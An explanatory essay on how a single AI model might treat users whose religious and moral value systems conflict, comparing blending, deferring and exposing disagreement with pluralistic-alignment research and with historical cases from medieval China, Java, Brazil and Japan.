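# Combining conflicting value systems in one AI's behavior

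## One AI and many value systems

People of almost every religion and moral outlook now bring their questions to the same few AI systems. Their value systems, meaning the connected beliefs that a group or tradition holds about what is good, required or forbidden, contradict each other in doctrine and in the duties they impose. A company that builds such an AI system has to decide how one model should behave toward all of these people. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once said that ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. The Associated Press quoted the remark in *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (ABC News, October 2026), in which scholars and believers warned that the idea does not account for how often traditions contradict one another.

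In a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Altman first says that ChatGPT should reflect the "collective moral view" of its users, and that he does not want to say average (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). A few sentences later he says weighted average, "or whatever", and adds that it will evolve over time. He also moves from talking about ChatGPT's users to talking about humanity as a whole. He was improvising, so it would be unfair to read this as a worked-out policy, but the phrase is definite enough to ask what carrying it out would require.

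Developers who want to average value systems would first need a population to average over, and ChatGPT's users are not a representative sample of humanity. They would also need to choose weights. Counting every person equally lets the largest religions dominate, while counting every tradition equally requires someone to decide how many traditions there are. If w_i is the weight of value system i, and u_i(y) is how well an answer y does by that system's standards, then the average score of y is the sum of w_i × u_i(y) over all the systems, and the model gives the answer that scores highest. This assumes that the scores share a unit, so that a Jain's horror of killing an animal can be added to another diner's mild liking for beef. The method also ranks only the answers that somebody has already listed. Burial and cremation have no midpoint, so averaging either picks the option with more weight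 behind it or favors a third arrangement that neither side asked for.

Some critics doubt that different value systems can be combined into one. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, the magazine editor Nathan Gardels argues that no single conception of the good life suits all times, places and peoples. The anthropologist Webb Keane, quoted by ABC News, objects to an earlier step, extracting moral principles from religions.

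### What sets a model's behavior

The way companies build these systems already produces something like an average of value systems, whether or not anyone intends it. In pretraining, the developer trains a large network to predict text across an enormous body of writing. Altman described the resulting base model as having learned from the collective of humanity, "good, bad, very diverse". It can continue a sermon or an atheist pamphlet with equal fluency. But its training text is slanted toward people who write a great deal online, because they supply more of it. Many of them don't know that they contributed, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

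In preference training, the next stage, the developer shows people two or more answers, asks which are better, and adjusts the model toward answers that these people, or a second model trained on their judgments, rate higher. Ziems and colleagues point out that the technical literature calls the annotators' judgments "human preferences", although clients and project managers often choose which values the annotators apply. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that the method tacitly assumes that the model should fit the average human preference and that disagreement among raters is noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) concludes that a model trained on pooled preferences may therefore encode one consensus value system. Of the training stages, this one is closest to Altman's average, and it works much like a voting rule.

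Besides the training data, the company has a written specification of how it wants the model to behave. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that ranks instructions by source: OpenAI, then the developers who build products on the model, then users. A few hard rules bind everyone, and the rest are defaults that developers and users can override. The model should refuse to help with a bomb no matter who asks, but it should generally insult a user who asks to be roasted, because the policy against abuse is only a default. OpenAI says it writes these rules down because models often work where no single answer is morally correct to everyone, and intelligence alone is not enough to settle the tradeoffs. This reason applies directly to religious disagreement.

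By contrast, in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, generally prefers cultivated judgment to strict rules. By good values it means care and practical wisdom rather than a fixed list of correct positions. It grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. The more a company relies on judgment, the more the model itself decides, when it answers, how to handle a user's contested moral question.

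The instructions for the particular occasion come last. A business that deploys the model, which Anthropic calls an operator, can tell it to serve as a tutor in a Catholic school or as a help desk for a bank, and the user can then add requests. OpenAI changed its guidance on this layer in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganizes the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should now use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend, and should by default follow relevant social norms. It should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not infer such a request from a guess about what the person would like to hear.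 These instructions can conflict slightly, for example when a user has mentioned Ramadan twice, which gives the model context about their life but is not a request for an Islamic answer.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that sets a further limit: a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." Mowshowitz judges the chain of command essentially unchanged. The specification is a target, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect it, partly because training lags behind revisions and partly because a model can learn the right outputs for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. Very few people have final authority over the specification. Altman told Carlson that he was the person to hold accountable for these decisions, since he or the board can overrule them. Fortune (2025) reported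 that he also conceded that the balance is impossible to get perfectly right.

### Conflicts of belief, of judgment and of duty

Value systems can clash over what is true, what is good, and what someone must do. The distinction matters because an AI that only talks can avoid taking sides in ways that an AI that acts cannot.

Some conflicts between value systems are about belief. Many Hindus believe that the dead are reborn, while most Christians believe that a person lives once and then faces judgment. These teachings cannot both be true as they stand, but an AI can report both without choosing between them. The conflict becomes a problem when a reply must presuppose one of them, as when a bereaved child asks where her grandmother is now.

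People can also agree on every fact and still rank values differently. One family puts loyalty to parents above a daughter's independence, and another puts her independence first. These judgments usually come in degrees, which leaves room for positions in between, though people disagree about whether such values can be traded off against each other at all.

Two duties conflict when nobody can perform the acts that both require. This depends on circumstances, such as time, money, space and physical limits, as much as on doctrine. A son who owes his father a vigil and his employer a night shift faces such a conflict within a single value system, without any disagreement about belief. Conversely, two neighbors may fast on the same day for incompatible reasons and never get in each other's way. Rescheduling sometimes resolves a conflict of duty. When it does not, someone still has to decide what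 to do, even after describing the disagreement accurately.

### Three answers, and three terms from research

An AI that meets any of these conflicts can blend the value systems, defer to context, or expose the conflict. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to lend money at interest. An AI that blends combines several value systems into one answer or policy for everyone, perhaps that moderate interest is acceptable but exploiting a desperate borrower is not. An AI that defers to context lets the user, role, place or institution determine which value system governs the answer, so the same model would explain the Islamic prohibition in an Islamic bank's app and quote interest rates in another bank's. An AI that exposes the conflict tells the user that value systems disagree, and how, without choosing among them. It would report that Muslim jurists have traditionally forbidden interest and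 that most other traditions now permit it, and give the reasons on each side.

Research on making AI systems serve people with different values is called pluralistic alignment, and its terms only partly overlap with these answers. Sorensen and colleagues introduced the three main ones. Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of acceptable opinion, means giving all the reasonable answers to a question, or a synthesis of them, in one response. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it, and they allow further restrictions to be imposed, for example for safety. Steerable pluralism means faithfully answering from a stated perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy. Distributional pluralism means giving answers in the same proportions as a stated population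 does.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, October 2026) restates these definitions and applies all three to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton response covers broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and leaving access as it is. A steerable model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility explains and follows that priority. If 50, 30 and 20 percent of a hypothetical population favor the respective options, a distributional model produces them at those rates. Wu and Bodhwani also require anyone who claims pluralism to say whose preferences count as the reference, whether those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup, which the earlier definitions left looser. Across the 29 works that met their criteria, they made 38 assignments to the three modes, with only 4 to Overton pluralism, 16 to steerable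 and 18 to distributional.

Overton pluralism is close to exposing the conflict, but a synthesis can cover every view without showing that they clash. Steerable pluralism is one of the abilities that deferring requires. It leaves open who may steer the AI, and whether a place or an institution may do so when the user has said nothing. None of the three terms refers specifically to blending, which is roughly what Sorensen and colleagues opposed when they criticized training toward averaged preferences.

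Distributional pluralism matches none of the three answers. Suppose that 60 percent of a population think assisted dying is wrong and 40 percent do not. About 60 percent of the people who ask a distributional model will then get the answer that it is wrong, and the rest will get the answer that it is not. Chance determines which answer a given person gets. The model does not blend the views, because no one receives a compromise. It does not defer either, because the user's own tradition does not affect the draw. And since each reply contains only one view, users do not learn from it that others disagree. The population's diversity appears only across all the replies together, which no user sees. A developer can introduce some deference by narrowing the reference population to the user's country or religious community, but the draw within that group is still random.

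This makes the mode useful for simulating a survey but awkward for giving advice. Sorensen and colleagues call the randomness undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control, and they note that the model will often express common opinions even when they are harmful. A model can also match the overall rate while badly misrepresenting the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group choose option A, and the model reverses the two figures. Its overall rate is still 50 percent, which is exactly right. Altman's phrase could mean either one averaged answer for everybody or many answers in humanity's proportions, and the two would feel very different to the person asking the question.

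### A menu, a funeral and a question

Three cases test the answers in different ways. In the first, an AI agent plans one menu for a dinner whose guests keep different food laws. Some keep kosher and so avoid pork, shellfish and any mixing of meat with milk. Some are Muslims who eat only halal meat, some are Hindus who eat no beef or no meat at all, and one is a Jain who also refuses onions and potatoes. Because these laws mostly forbid foods rather than require them, one menu may satisfy them all, but each new guest leaves fewer dishes to choose from. Several of the rules concern who slaughtered the animal and which kitchen and pots were used, which the agent can't learn from an online menu. Guests of the same religion also differ in strictness, and the host may not know how. The guests should also enjoy the dinner, and a dish that no law forbids may be one that nobody would choose for a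 celebration.

The funeral is harder because there is only one body to bury or cremate. An AI agent is making the arrangements for a family in which some relatives' religion requires them to bury the dead man and others' requires them to cremate him. Each side sees the other rite as failing him, not as a second-best version of its own. Nobody can ask him what he wanted or reverse a cremation. If one of the religions calls for a prompt burial, waiting for the family to agree works against that side. The person instructing the agent probably belongs to one of the two sides.

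In the last case, a user asks whether assisted dying is wrong, and the model only has to reply. It has no information about the user's country, faith, age or health. The user may be a student or someone with a terminal diagnosis, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation. Carlson asked Altman about a version of this problem, and Altman thought aloud, reserving the right to change his mind. He could imagine ChatGPT telling a terminally ill person what their country's law allows, without advocating it, and said he did not think ChatGPT "should be for or against things". A country's law determines what a doctor there may do, but the user asked whether assisted dying is wrong. People under the same law disagree about that, often because they disagree about whether a person's life is theirs to end.

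## How medieval China argued over conflicting teachings and ritual duties

Between the fourth and seventh centuries, Chinese courts argued several times over whether Buddhist monks had to bow to the emperor. The state's ritual code, later called Confucian, required subjects to bow to their ruler and children to bow to their parents. The Buddhist monastic code forbade monks to pay homage to a layperson, so a monk who came before the emperor had to break one of the two codes.

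Rescheduling could not resolve the conflict between the two codes, but the conflict depended on three assumptions: every subject must bow to the emperor, a monk is a subject like any other, and the emperor is a layman like any other. Over three centuries, people at court found ways to deny each assumption. In doing so, they worked out general positions on how conflicting teachings relate, and those positions also apply to the idea that one AI could speak for every tradition.

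### The demand and the exemption

In 340, Yu Bing, an official at the Eastern Jin court, became the first on record to try to make the monks bow, as Bender recounts in *Discursive Paradigms for Relating the “Three Teachings” in China’s Period of Division* (2023). Yu argued that exempting them discarded rites that China had kept for a hundred generations, and that a king's teaching must be single, because two teachings bring disorder. He accepted that people could practice Buddhism at home and that educated men might study it, but he objected to a public refusal to bow because it implied a second source of authority. Other officials, including He Chong, replied that an emperor should be as broad as heaven and let the monks pursue what they took to be good, and the monks kept their exemption.

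In 402 Huan Xuan, the general who then controlled the Jin court, raised the demand again, saying that reverence could not be divided in two. The monk Huiyuan answered that monks were guests from beyond the ordinary world, and that the court already expected different conduct from soldiers in the field and from foreigners. The comparison with soldiers was apt because soldiers do something for the state that its civil officials cannot, and Huiyuan thought monks did too, since no government can free its people from suffering. This is an early and clear case of deferring by context, in which a person's role decides which code applies.

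Huiyuan's second defense fits awkwardly with his first, which was that monks live by principles opposed to the world's. He assured Huan Xuan that the rules for lay Buddhists matched the king's system like the two halves of a tally. Monks, he said, brought blessings to their families and to the empire, so a monk who did not bow was still not lacking in respect. He also said that the Buddha and Confucius ultimately had the same aim. But if everyone has the same aim, it is less clear why monks need an exemption from bowing.

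Huan Xuan gave way, but officials went on protesting. In 404 two of them cited the ancient line that everyone in the land is the king's subject, and Huan replied that the emperor let each tradition follow its own way. This was a victory at one southern court. Palumbo argues in *Exemption not Granted* (2017) that medieval Chinese regimes were unforgiving in their overall response, especially in the north, although rulers often gave generous patronage to the Buddhist clergy.

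### From difference to supersession

Bender sorts the arguments of these centuries into four patterns. Each arose partly in response to the one before it and continued after the next appeared.

Under the difference pattern, the teachings apply to the same domain and have fundamentally different implications. Yu Bing argued this way, and so did Huiyuan when he called monks guests. In the north, two officials told the ruler Shi Hu that the Buddha was a foreign god whom neither the emperor nor the Chinese people should worship. A monk named Daoheng accepted the difference and defended Buddhism anyway. He admitted that monks had no visible use in worldly affairs but said they helped the state in hidden ways, by bringing good harvests and preventing plagues. This defense depends heavily on the ruler's patience, because an opponent can agree that Buddhism is entirely different and conclude that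 it should be removed.

Convergence, the claim that different teachings share one source or lead to the same end, removes that opening. Sun Chuo had already written in the fourth century that Confucius and the Buddha were the same, and that their teachings looked different because each man was responding to his own age. The obvious objection is that Confucius never mentioned rebirth, which is central to Buddhism. Wang Mi replied that Confucius had been busy rescuing the people of his time from their defects and so spoke only about this life. Another defender, Daogao, thought Confucius would have taught about past and future lives if he had lived in a less troubled period.

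For most of the fifth century this was the usual way to defend Buddhism in southern China. It is hard to refute, but mainly because its defenders can interpret any silence as agreement. Bender adds that if no difference in ritual, ethics, metaphysics or gods belongs to the core of a teaching, it is difficult to say what the teaching is. Some people acted on the idea. Zhang Rong (444–497), who believed that Buddhism and Daoism had the same root, told his family to bury him with both Buddhist and Daoist ceremonies. This worked because the family could perform both. If one teaching had required burial and the other cremation, a shared root would not have helped them do both.

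The defenders of convergence had also left themselves open to an objection. If Buddhism states openly what Confucius left implicit, a ruler may ask why he should keep the less explicit version. This leads to supersession, the claim that one teaching contains or completes the others and so makes them unnecessary. Daoists began to use that claim against Buddhism in the fifth century. They had an old legend that Laozi, the supposed founder of Daoism, had traveled west and become the Buddha, or taught him, in order to convert the barbarians. Around 467 Gu Huan wrote that Buddhism and Daoism matched like two halves of a tally, an image Huiyuan had used to protect the monks. But Gu went on to argue that Buddhism was the version designed for foreigners and should not compete with Daoism in China. Buddhists answered with the reverse legend, in which Laozi and Confucius were the Buddha's disciples,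 sent ahead to prepare the Chinese.

Emperors saw that this was useful. Emperor Wu of the Liang dynasty, who reigned from 502 to 549, wrote a poem about studying Confucius in his youth, Daoist books in middle age and Buddhist scriptures late in life, when he found that the Buddhist scriptures outshone the rest as the sun outshines the stars. He abolished meat offerings in state sacrifices. According to the hymns for the new rites, the ancient kings had allowed meat only because their people were not yet ready for anything better. He also tried to make himself the supreme disciplinary authority over the Buddhist clergy. He seems to have partly suppressed Daoism as well, although historians disagree about how far he went and some doubt that he did it at all.

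### Wei Yuansong and Dao'an

In northern China, Emperor Wu of the Northern Zhou dynasty (reigned 561–578) held a series of court debates on the teachings in the 560s. Surviving accounts differ on why. According to one, he had heard a prophecy that someone in black would overthrow him, and Buddhist monks wore black. According to another, he wanted to give the three teachings equal standing to calm a quarrelsome population.

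In 567 a former monk, Wei Yuansong, sent the ruler of Zhou a memorial. Wei wrote that the Buddha's mind rests on compassion for all beings, so benefiting the people and aiding the state is enough to match it. He wanted temples that would welcome everyone and make no distinction between clergy and laity. His plan kept the Buddhist names but left no monks. The shrines of the city gods would serve as the temples, the towns as the monks' quarters, husbands and wives as the holy community, and the ruler as the Buddha.

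Bender thinks that Wei was trying to save his religion from shrinking into mere monasticism, and the memorial doesn't read as hostile. But the emperor later defended his measures against Buddhism in nearly the same words. He argued that since the emperor was the Buddha, people could stop worshipping images, and old people could take the place of senior monks. In 574 he founded a state-run abbey to reconcile the three teachings and replace them under his own authority, and he purged Buddhism and supposedly Daoism too. Treating the emperor as the Buddha would also settle the quarrel over bowing, because a rule against bowing to laymen gives monks no reason not to bow to the Buddha.

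Anyone who looks for what religions have in common can end up reasoning like Wei. They find that every religion teaches compassion, decide that compassion is what matters, and then see the monastery, the food law or the burial rite as optional. A well-meaning AI could do this by answering a question about a ritual duty with the general value the ritual is supposed to express.

Claims that the teachings were the same do not have to end this way. For decades such claims had helped keep Buddhism legal, and both its enemies and its friends had used claims that the teachings differed. Bender concludes that by the end of the period, people could argue from either claim for tolerating or suppressing any of the teachings. It is unclear how much the theory influenced the emperor, who had political reasons to want control of the monasteries.

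Some Buddhists answered Wei's proposal by again insisting that the teachings converge. Others claimed that Buddhism superseded Daoism, and the emperor had one such treatise burned at court. The monk Dao'an then took a different approach in a dialogue, *There Are Two Teachings*. In it, a friendly young man says that the three teachings all encourage goodness and agree in their deeper principles. An elder, who speaks for Dao'an, rejects this claim each time. He is right to be wary, because the young man eventually argues that since Confucius and Laozi teach the same thing as the Buddha, and are enough to transform the people, China has no need of foreign scriptures.

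The elder's main argument runs as follows. A teaching is a way of explaining a principle, and a principle is what a teaching explains. Teachings that bear different fruits must therefore explain different principles, and if they all explained a single principle, they would really be one teaching. Confucianism and Daoism lead to benevolence and long life, which are goods within the world. Buddhism leads out of the cycle of rebirth altogether. So the principles differ, and neither side can contain or complete the other. ("Fruits" is Bender's translation. The Chinese word, *guo*, can also mean "really", and on that reading Dao'an says only that teachings which really differ cannot share a principle.)

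Dao'an therefore gave the teachings separate domains. He held that Confucianism and Daoism save the body and Buddhism saves the spirit, and that the emperor is master of the worldly teaching and the Buddha is master of the other. This is compartmentalization, which assigns contradictory teachings to separate domains, roles or occasions so that they do not apply to the same case. The division left Buddhism with a smaller role. Earlier defenders had boasted that Buddhist precepts made people better subjects, but Dao'an said almost nothing about lay Buddhists and treated his religion as a matter for monks. He told the young man not to worry about Buddhism's effect on the state, because the Zhou governed so well that grain was rotting in the storehouses. Bender calls this blatant flattery. It does not seem to have impressed the emperor.

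### Does the argument work?

Dao'an infers too quickly that different fruits come from different principles. A doctor following a single principle may prescribe rest to one patient and exercise to another. Sun Chuo had similarly said that the sages gave different instructions to different ages. Dao'an needs a difference in fruits that circumstances cannot explain, and he has a fairly good case, because a long life within the cycle of rebirth and an escape from it are different ends even for the same person at the same time. A believer in convergence could answer that the first is a step toward the second, but this ranks one teaching above the other, and supersession began with such a ranking.

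A thousand years later the monk Hanshan Deqing (1546–1623) tried to separate the two questions. He accepted that the three teachings have different final results, but held that they all begin with giving up attachment to the self through tranquility and insight. If he was right, teachings can share a method and still lead to different results. *Syncretism Reconsidered* (Chu, 2008) shows how Deqing found this practice in Confucius. In a classic text's phrase about abiding in the highest good, he took the word for "abiding" to mean Buddhist meditative calm, and he took the word for making virtue known to mean enlightenment. His claim of a common starting point is much less convincing if these words keep their Confucian meanings.

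Dao'an's division between body and spirit has a different weakness, because not everyone agreed that there was a separate spirit to govern. In Huiyuan's *Discussion on Monks not bowing before the kings*, written more than a century and a half earlier, an objector says that spirit and body perish together, as a fire goes out when its wood is gone. Huiyuan replies that the spirit responds to things without being a thing, and so survives when they change. If the objector is right, Dao'an's division leaves Buddhism nothing to govern. The division was supposed to make it unnecessary to settle disagreements between the teachings, but it assumes an answer to this one.

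Dao'an's division between body and spirit also does not help monks who refuse to bow to the emperor. He put the body under the worldly teaching, with the emperor as its master, and bowing is an act of the body. On a strict reading, a monk should therefore bow, though his spirit need not submit.

### The demand of 608

In 608, Emperor Yang of the Sui dynasty tried to make monks bow to him. The Buddhist translator Yancong wrote a reply arguing that the duty to bow depended on who a person was. Laozi had been a royal scribe and Confucius a minister, he argued, so their teachings naturally involved bowing. They were rules for officials, and even Confucians excused recluses from them. Yancong also argued that an emperor is always the reincarnation of a bodhisattva, a being on the way to becoming a Buddha. The emperor therefore belonged partly to the monks' world and should not demand that they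 bow to him.

The part about officials is weak because a rule can bind people who do not share its author's job. The same code also required children to bow to their parents, which has nothing to do with holding office. The part about the emperor is cleverer but risky, since Wei Yuansong had used the emperor's holiness to argue that monks were unnecessary.

Compartmentalization did catch on among officials. When Emperor Gaozong of the Tang dynasty considered making Buddhist monks and Daoist priests bow in 662, several courtiers protested that Confucian ritual applied only within the royal domain and that the clergy's teachings had nothing to do with government. A monk had devised this position under threat, and now the emperor's own officials were arguing for it. By then, however, government offices routinely supervised the monasteries. Bender observes that the idea of separate realms was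 gaining acceptance just as the institutions were making it untenable.

He also warns against taking these debates as a picture of religious life. Educated men conducted them, mostly at court and under rules of rhetoric that favored neat oppositions, and the debates were partly detached from what local communities did. Those communities often treated the teachings as a flexible stock of ideas and practices, and many people kept contradictory ones separate without any theory. The count of three also came late, so someone in the year 400 who wanted to give every tradition equal weight would have had trouble deciding how many there were. The first surviving text that clearly uses "Three Teachings" for Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism is the title of Emperor Wu of Liang's poem.

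### Later claims to include everything

By the late imperial period it was common to say that the three teachings were one. Historians usually called this syncretism, the combining of elements from different religious traditions. Timothy Brook objected to the label in *Rethinking Syncretism* (1993) because it obscures the differences between several strategies. *Reconciling the Three Teachings*, an article about the playwright Tu Long (1543–1605), summarizes his argument. Confucian thinkers and Buddhist masters usually treated their own tradition as orthodox and superior to the other two. Popular texts, which minor scholars wrote for readers with even less schooling, often tried to incorporate all three in full.

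According to the article, the line between elite and popular was probably not so clear. Tu Long was an educated man who wrote treatises on the teachings, but he also wrote a play in which a Daoist immortal and a Buddhist master travel the same path, and he never acted as the defender of any one tradition.

Chu uses the term "unequal ecumenism" for the habit that Brook found among the elite. One early writer compared Buddhism to the sun, Daoism to the moon and Confucianism to the five stars, so all three shine but Buddhism is the brightest. The monk Ouyi Zhixu (1599–1655) agreed with Confucians that children owe their parents devotion, and added that only Buddhism fulfills this duty completely. Both writers sincerely praised other traditions while ranking Buddhism above them.

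In the twentieth century, some Taiwanese sects still claimed to be superior because they included other religions. Their members told Jordan (1988) "over and over" that their sect was better than Buddhism, Daoism, Confucianism, Islam or Christianity because it incorporated all five. In *Syncretism & Sectarian Behavior in Taiwan*, Jordan distinguishes this argument from three other things that people call syncretism. Religions absorb outside influences whether or not anyone intends it. Founders deliberately copy features that a proper religion is supposed to have, such as a calendar or scriptures. Some groups define themselves by what they reject in an older tradition, which Jordan calls negative syncretism.

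The Unity Sect claimed a line of patriarchs that ran from China's legendary founding heroes through Confucius and Laozi, moved to India with the Buddha, and returned to China with the Chan (Zen) masters. These men had supposedly passed their inner teachings to the sect and left only the outer ones to ordinary believers. On this account, the sect is older than the religions it includes, and nobody needs those religions' separate temples and clergy any longer.

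Jordan also noticed that the sects tended to claim the prestigious parts of a tradition, such as its formal rites, and to denounce things like celibacy, ecstatic trance and temples dirty with incense. So when a sect said that it included Buddhism, it meant a selection made by its own members, which would have excluded the way of life of many Buddhist monks and nuns.

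## How people practise contradictory traditions together

Most people who live with contradictory traditions do so in everyday life, without having to defend it to a ruler. They eat with neighbours who hold different beliefs, or have a child blessed at one tradition's place of worship and a parent's funeral at another's. Anthropologists and historians have described such arrangements in detail, and psychologists have tested whether one person can hold two explanations that seem incompatible. This research shows what people manage to do, but it cannot show that the beliefs are compatible or that the arrangements treated everyone fairly.

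### One speech, several meanings

The anthropologist Andrew Beatty studied village religion at the eastern end of Java, where pious Muslims live beside followers of older Javanese teachings, members of a mystical sect and Hindus. Some of the Javanists contrast the Koran, a "dry book", with the human body, a "wet book" full of symbols that the Koran cannot reach. These neighbors nonetheless share a ritual meal, the slametan, which consists of offerings, symbolic foods, a formal speech and a prayer. According to *The slametan* (Beatty, 1999), the speech explains the meal at length and everyone present assents, but in private they disagree about what the meal means. The ceremony is supposed to express a shared view of God, humanity and the world, but it "represents nobody's views in particular".

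The wording of the speech makes this possible without resolving the contradiction. In *The sanctuary* (1999), another chapter of the same book, Beatty notes that the speech hardly varies between speakers and relies on generalities, ambiguities and wordplay. Speakers avoid controversial names and rarely mention even the village. Beatty compares the speech to a careful diplomatic statement that nobody can quibble with, but adds that the guests still feel they have said and shared something important.

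This differs from blending, which produces a position that somebody could hold, because the guests at a slametan share only a form of words and a meal. An AI could use the technique well if the host of the mixed dinner asked it for a few words of thanks before the food. It would work badly for a user who asks whether assisted dying is wrong, because an ambiguous reply lets each reader believe that the AI agrees with them. Villagers have lived beside one another long enough to know that they interpret the words differently, but someone alone with a chatbot has no neighbor to compare interpretations with.

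Guests at the slametan also have to do very little. They sit, listen and eat, and no one's religion requires an act that another's forbids. The village has a similar arrangement in its sanctuary, which belongs to the whole population and which each group visits in its own way. Neither arrangement would help a family that has to choose between burial and cremation.

It is harder to judge how contented the villagers are. Beatty lists "borrowing, ambiguity, avoidance, suppression and irony" as habits closely tied to the demands of village life, and two of the five are ways of keeping quiet. In his review *Andrew Beatty, Varieties of Javanese Religion. An Anthropological Account*, Headley (2000) admires the book but points out that the villagers lived under a dictatorship and kept their religious variety well hidden. He also asks why the book includes mystics who elegantly deflate Muslim pretensions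 but no equally entertaining Muslim who makes fun of the mystics. He suggests that the Muslims' comments may have been intolerant. If they were, the peace at the meal may have depended more on restraint than on goodwill.

### The front room and the veranda

Enslaved Africans and their descendants in Brazil founded several religions in which worshippers sing and dance until a deity possesses one of them. The best known is Candomblé, which honors the orixás, deities of Yoruba origin. Tambor de Mina, a related religion in the northern city of São Luís, also honors the voduns of Dahomey, in what is now Benin. Many worshippers were also Catholic and matched their deities with saints.

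The French sociologist Roger Bastide (1898–1974) explained how people could belong to both Candomblé and the Catholic Church with what he called the *principe de coupure*, the principle of the cut. He introduced it in a 1955 article, according to Leal (2025) in *Ferretti, Bastide, o sincretismo e a Casa das Minas*. Bastide held that people sort the world into closed compartments. Things inside one compartment can share in each other's nature, while things in different compartments can only correspond, as an orixá corresponds to a saint. The same person could therefore practise both religions, and take part in secular life, without feeling a contradiction. Bastide warned that the word "syncretism" was misleading without this principle, because the traditions were not mixed. Like Dao'an's two realms, this is compartmentalization, but people did it by habit, without having to work out a doctrine.

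A Tambor de Mina ceremony fits the principle closely. De Laveleye (1993), in *Syncrétisme afro-brésilien*, describes worshippers who first gather at a Catholic altar, usually in the room nearest the street, with the shutters open. Accompanied by a hired band, they pray in Latin to the saint who corresponds to their deity. Then they close the chapel and its shutters and move to a veranda at the back of the house. There, initiates play African drums, the songs are in Fon or Yoruba, and the deities possess the dancers. The worshippers say that saints "do not descend", meaning that a saint never causes a trance, and this keeps Catholicism out of the African rite. De Laveleye concludes that they have set two rituals side by side without joining them, although they place saints and deities in one picture of the universe.

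However, the cut applies mainly to the saints. In most houses, the dancers on the veranda also receive a King of Portugal, a King of France, a Muslim King of Turkey and the *caboclos*, spirits associated with Brazil's villages and forests. In a traditional ceremony, the caboclos may enter only after the worshippers have honored the African deities. One well-known religious leader identified the King of France with both Louis XIII and Saint Louis, who lived four centuries apart. He saw no problem with this, because a spirit may well be two men. De Laveleye therefore rejects Bastide's view that the religion stayed isolated from the many peoples around it.

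Sérgio Ferretti, a Brazilian anthropologist who worked for many years at the Casa das Minas, the oldest such house in São Luís, made a broader objection. He denied that its members lived in a world of sealed compartments. They were Brazilians, he wrote, and they reconciled things that look irreconcilable to outsiders. He found four relations between the traditions in the same religious life:

- Ideas about God and reincarnation converged.
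- Deities and saints ran in parallel.
- People mixed the traditions in baptism and in the Mass on the seventh day after a death.
- They kept them separate in certain rites of the house, including its own drumming for the dead.

Bastide's principle describes the last of these well and the third badly.

Bastide saw little mixture at the Casa das Minas, but he based this view on a brief visit in 1951 and two earlier studies. Nunes Pereira, whose mother had been an initiate there, insisted that the house was purely African and that its voduns were not saints. Octávio Eduardo reported that its members did link voduns with saints. At one feast, for example, children ate beside dogs while possessed dancers circled them, singing in Fon and honoring both Saint Lazarus and the vodun Sapata. Leal shows that Bastide followed Pereira and left out Eduardo's contrary evidence. Bastide's theory of how people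 cope with two traditions was also partly a ranking of those people. He called syncretism "degradation". According to Hofbauer (2012), in *Pureza nagô, (re)africanização, dessincretização*, he praised Candomblé as a source of solidarity and condemned macumba, a more mixed religion of the cities, as social parasitism.

Eduardo reported that the same person might say that Saint Barbara, in her capacity as a "mystery", was the vodun Sobo, and then explain that saints and voduns were different beings. This may not show that people hold contradictory beliefs without discomfort. Eduardo wrote to his supervisor that he thought the woman who told him Saint Barbara was Sobo had later tried to mislead him. An outsider who hears two incompatible statements cannot always tell whether the speaker believes both, is explaining something subtle, or wants to end the conversation.

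### Kami, buddhas and the decree of 1868

When Buddhism reached Japan in the sixth century, people there already worshipped kami, the deities of particular places, families and natural forces. The monks did not ask them to stop, and by the eighth century monks were reciting scriptures to benefit the kami at temples attached to shrines. The court came to honor one kami, Hachiman, as a bodhisattva. A later theory held that each kami was the local form, or "trace", of a buddha or bodhisattva who was its "original ground". Many people therefore identified the sun goddess Amaterasu with Dainichi, the cosmic buddha.

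The theory removed the contradiction by ranking the two sides, because an original outranks its trace. In the fifteenth century the shrine priest Yoshida Kanetomo reversed the ranking by claiming that the kami were the originals. Each side could use the same structure to claim that it had superseded the other, as with the Chinese legends about Laozi and the Buddha. Some priests kept a strict boundary despite the theory. At Ise, the shrine of Amaterasu, they avoided Buddhist words, calling scriptures "dyed paper" and monks "long-hairs", although monks shave their heads.

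Ordinary households went to the shrine for festivals and for blessings on their children, and to the temple for funerals and memorial services. Shrine tradition treats death as polluting, which gave its priests a reason to leave funerals to the monks. From the seventeenth century the Tokugawa shogunate also made households register with a Buddhist temple to prove that they were not Christian, which gave the temples a near monopoly on funerals. This seemingly easygoing custom therefore owed a good deal to the persecution of Christians, whose religion did not allow them to practise others alongside it.

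In 1868 the new Meiji government, which wanted to tie the emperor's authority to the kami, ordered shrines and temples to separate. Shrines had to remove Buddhist images and stop using Buddhist titles for kami, and the monks who served at shrines had to return to lay life. Many became shrine priests. The decrees did not call for destruction, but in many districts officials and crowds smashed statues, burned scriptures and closed temples. The government also promoted Shinto funerals, and in 1873 it banned cremation, which it regarded as Buddhist. Until it lifted the ban two years later, the state had settled the dispute over funerals for every family in the country.

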